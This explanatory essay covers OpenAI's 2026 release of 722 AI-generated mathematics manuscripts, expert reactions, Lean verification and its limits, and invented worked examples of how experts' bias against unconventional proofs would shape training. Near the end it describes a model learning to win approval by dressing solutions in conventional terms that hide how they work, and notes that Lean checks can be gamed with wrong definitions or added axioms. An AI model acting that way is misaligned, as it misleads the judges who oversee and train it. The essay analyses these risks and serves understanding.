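On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

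OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in an internal audit. But Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the error in the withdrawn papers, so it isn't clear how much this episode reveals about expert readers.

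Mathematicians' first verdicts varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The article also reports that a version of ChatGPT, when asked, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination".

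Reactions like these could easily lead a judge to reject correct work, but none of them is a confirmed mistake, because the reports don't say whether the manuscripts were correct. The two mathematicians also seem to have objected to the writing rather than to an unconventional idea, and an editor can reasonably turn down a correct proof that readers can't follow. OpenAI seems to accept part of the complaint, since it promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve citations and explanations in future releases.

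Other experts quickly praised surprising results. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who had done this would win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, with "no questions asked". Such praise shows that experts don't automatically dismiss startling work from a machine, though it doesn't establish that the proof is right.

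Later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most specialists had long assumed to be true. The hypothesis concerns puzzles such as 3-SAT, in which one has to answer yes or no for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than a thousand billion billion billion for 100 variables. Better methods exist, but the hypothesis implies that the time needed by any method still grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. OpenAI says its model found a method whose worst-case time grows more slowly than exponentially.

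Inc. Russia reports that hundreds of papers have relied on the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate it in 1999, are two of the three specialists checking the claimed disproof. They took on the task even though they would be likely to refuse if experts rejected anything that contradicted their central assumptions. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately at the specialists' request. Impagliazzo and Paturi may not be typical, though, and the Lean proof gave them a reason to take the claim seriously, which most unconventional work doesn't offer.

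### What Lean settles and what it leaves to experts

A Lean proof starts with a precise statement of the theorem. Lean then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the axioms, the system's basic assumptions. If the whole proof passes, the formal statement follows from those axioms. A mathematician may find the argument ugly or bizarre, but that is no longer a reason to doubt it.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims to prove the famous open conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any such even number is 1 plus another odd number. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, also warns about extra axioms. An author who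 adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line.

The Lean proof may also differ from the argument that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician could therefore find a real gap in the paper but be wrong to conclude that the problem was unsolved.

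Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, corrected him. The model had found existing solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. A computer could have checked every proof without revealing that the problems had already been solved.

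Questions of credit also remain. OpenAI released ten other results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, but *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reports that some mathematicians still objected to the company's conduct. Understanding a proof also takes longer than checking it. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release said their role was not to validate the results. They called publication a first step towards human understanding.

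Entrenchment is probably less of a danger in most of these remaining tasks. To check a definition or find an earlier proof, a mathematician needs to know what people in the field mean and what they have already done, so her conventional knowledge helps. That knowledge could mislead her more when she judges whether a strange argument works, but Lean can check the argument instead. However, more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so experts still had to judge those arguments themselves.

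### When caution pays

Even an expert who rejects half of all correct unconventional solutions may be the right person to ask, because most unconventional solutions may be wrong. Suppose experts accept 50% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, while less expert judges accept 70% and 40%. (These rates are invented.)

If 20 of 100 solutions are correct, the experts wrongly reject 10 and wrongly accept 4, a total of 14 errors. The less expert judges wrongly reject 6 and wrongly accept 32, a total of 38 errors. If 95 of the 100 are correct, the experts make about 48 errors, nearly all of them rejections of correct work, and the less expert judges make about 31.

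The two groups make equally many errors when the share of correct solutions, *p*, satisfies

0.5*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.35/0.55, or about 64%.

| Correct solutions in 100 | Experts' errors | Less expert judges' errors | Errors from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 38 | 80 |
| 64 | 34 | 34 | 36 |
| 95 | 48 | 31 | 5 |

When 95 solutions are correct, a judge who accepted every solution without reading it would make fewer errors than either group. The less expert judges make fewer errors than the more expert ones at that point because they accept more solutions, which doesn't mean they are better at telling good work from bad.

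The experts' approval is much more informative. They accept correct solutions ten times as often as wrong ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 10. Approval from the less expert judges multiplies the odds by only 70/40, or 1.75. Rejections from either group are about equally informative and roughly halve the odds. If 95% of solutions are correct, the odds start at 19 to 1 and are still 10 to 1 after an expert rejects a solution, so it would be sensible to send it for another check instead of throwing it away.

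One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. A firm that builds a bridge from a faulty design loses far more than one that overlooks a slightly cheaper design. Even when 95% of solutions are correct, the experts are the better choice if wrongly accepting a solution does more than about 11 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

The share of correct work depends heavily on what reaches the judge. Almost all the proofs of famous conjectures that strangers send to well-known mathematicians are wrong, so Bauerschmidt's instinct to delete such an email would usually be right. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had selected the results it considered significant for the 722 manuscripts. The company says the model failed on thousands of other problems, so a judge who had seen every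 attempt would have had more reason to be suspicious than one who saw only the selection.

Nobody knows what share of the 722 manuscripts is correct. OpenAI initially withdrew or revised 17 of them, about 2%, but that counts only problems already found, and some of the revisions were minor. If the share that is correct is well above 64%, experts with the invented rates would make more errors than less expert judges. In practice, many less expert judges couldn't follow these papers, so their verdicts might be little better than guesses.

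### What biased verdicts would teach a model

When developers train a model on expert verdicts, collecting more verdicts reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not the effect of a bias that experts share. If half of all experts reject a certain kind of correct solution, asking more experts will only measure that rejection rate more precisely. Boudreau and colleagues make the same point about grants, where neither averaging more scores nor hiding names can remove a general bias against novel proposals.

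General severity is less of a problem than a penalty for unconventional work. If a judge marks every solution one point too low and developers use only her comparisons between two solutions, the missing point makes no difference. A penalty for unconventional work does affect the comparison whenever one solution is conventional and the other isn't.

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. Its conventional method is right 80% of the time and its unconventional method 95%. Suppose also that experts accept 90% of correct conventional solutions, 50% of correct unconventional ones and 5% of wrong solutions of either kind. They would then approve the conventional method 73% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) and the unconventional one 48% of the time, so training the model on their verdicts would favour the less accurate method. Even an unconventional method that was always right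 would get only 50% approval, less than a conventional method that was right more than about 53% of the time.

How far the model shifts depends on the training. Developers often reward approval but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If the penalty is *β* times the relative entropy between the new behaviour and the old, the best result for the model is

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / *β*)

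Here the odds are how often the model uses one method relative to the other, and the reward is each method's approval rate. With *β* = 0.1 and both methods equally common at first, training on expert verdicts makes the conventional method about 12 times as common as the unconventional one. If the reward is the share of each method's answers that pass an outcome check, the unconventional method becomes about 4.5 times as common as the conventional one.

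| Invented example | Uses the unconventional method | Correct answers | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 60% |
| After training on expert verdicts | 7% | 81% | 71% |
| After training on an outcome check | 82% | 92% | 52% |

A developer who looked only at approval would think the first kind of training had worked, because approval rises from 60% to 71%, even though the share of correct answers falls. The developer would also rate the model with the most correct answers as the worst of the three.

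Less expert judges wouldn't necessarily be a better source of training data. In the earlier example, experts approve correct unconventional solutions 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 30 points for less expert judges. Training on expert verdicts therefore rewards correctness more strongly among unconventional solutions, but those verdicts are misleading for comparisons between unconventional and conventional solutions. Less expert judges accept 40% of wrong unconventional solutions, so a model could often get their approval with work that only looks clever.

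A model might also learn to present an unusual solution in familiar terms. That would help if the explanation were accurate, since mathematicians complained that they couldn't follow some of OpenAI's manuscripts. But judges who approve whatever sounds conventional would also reward an account that hides how the solution works.

The bias can become harder to correct as training continues. Once a model rarely produces unconventional solutions, experts have few chances to see one succeed and change their minds. When outcomes can be checked quickly, developers can test a random sample of rejected solutions to see how many were correct. In medicine, however, the only convincing check on a new treatment may take years, and by then developers may have used the experts' original verdicts to train several more models.
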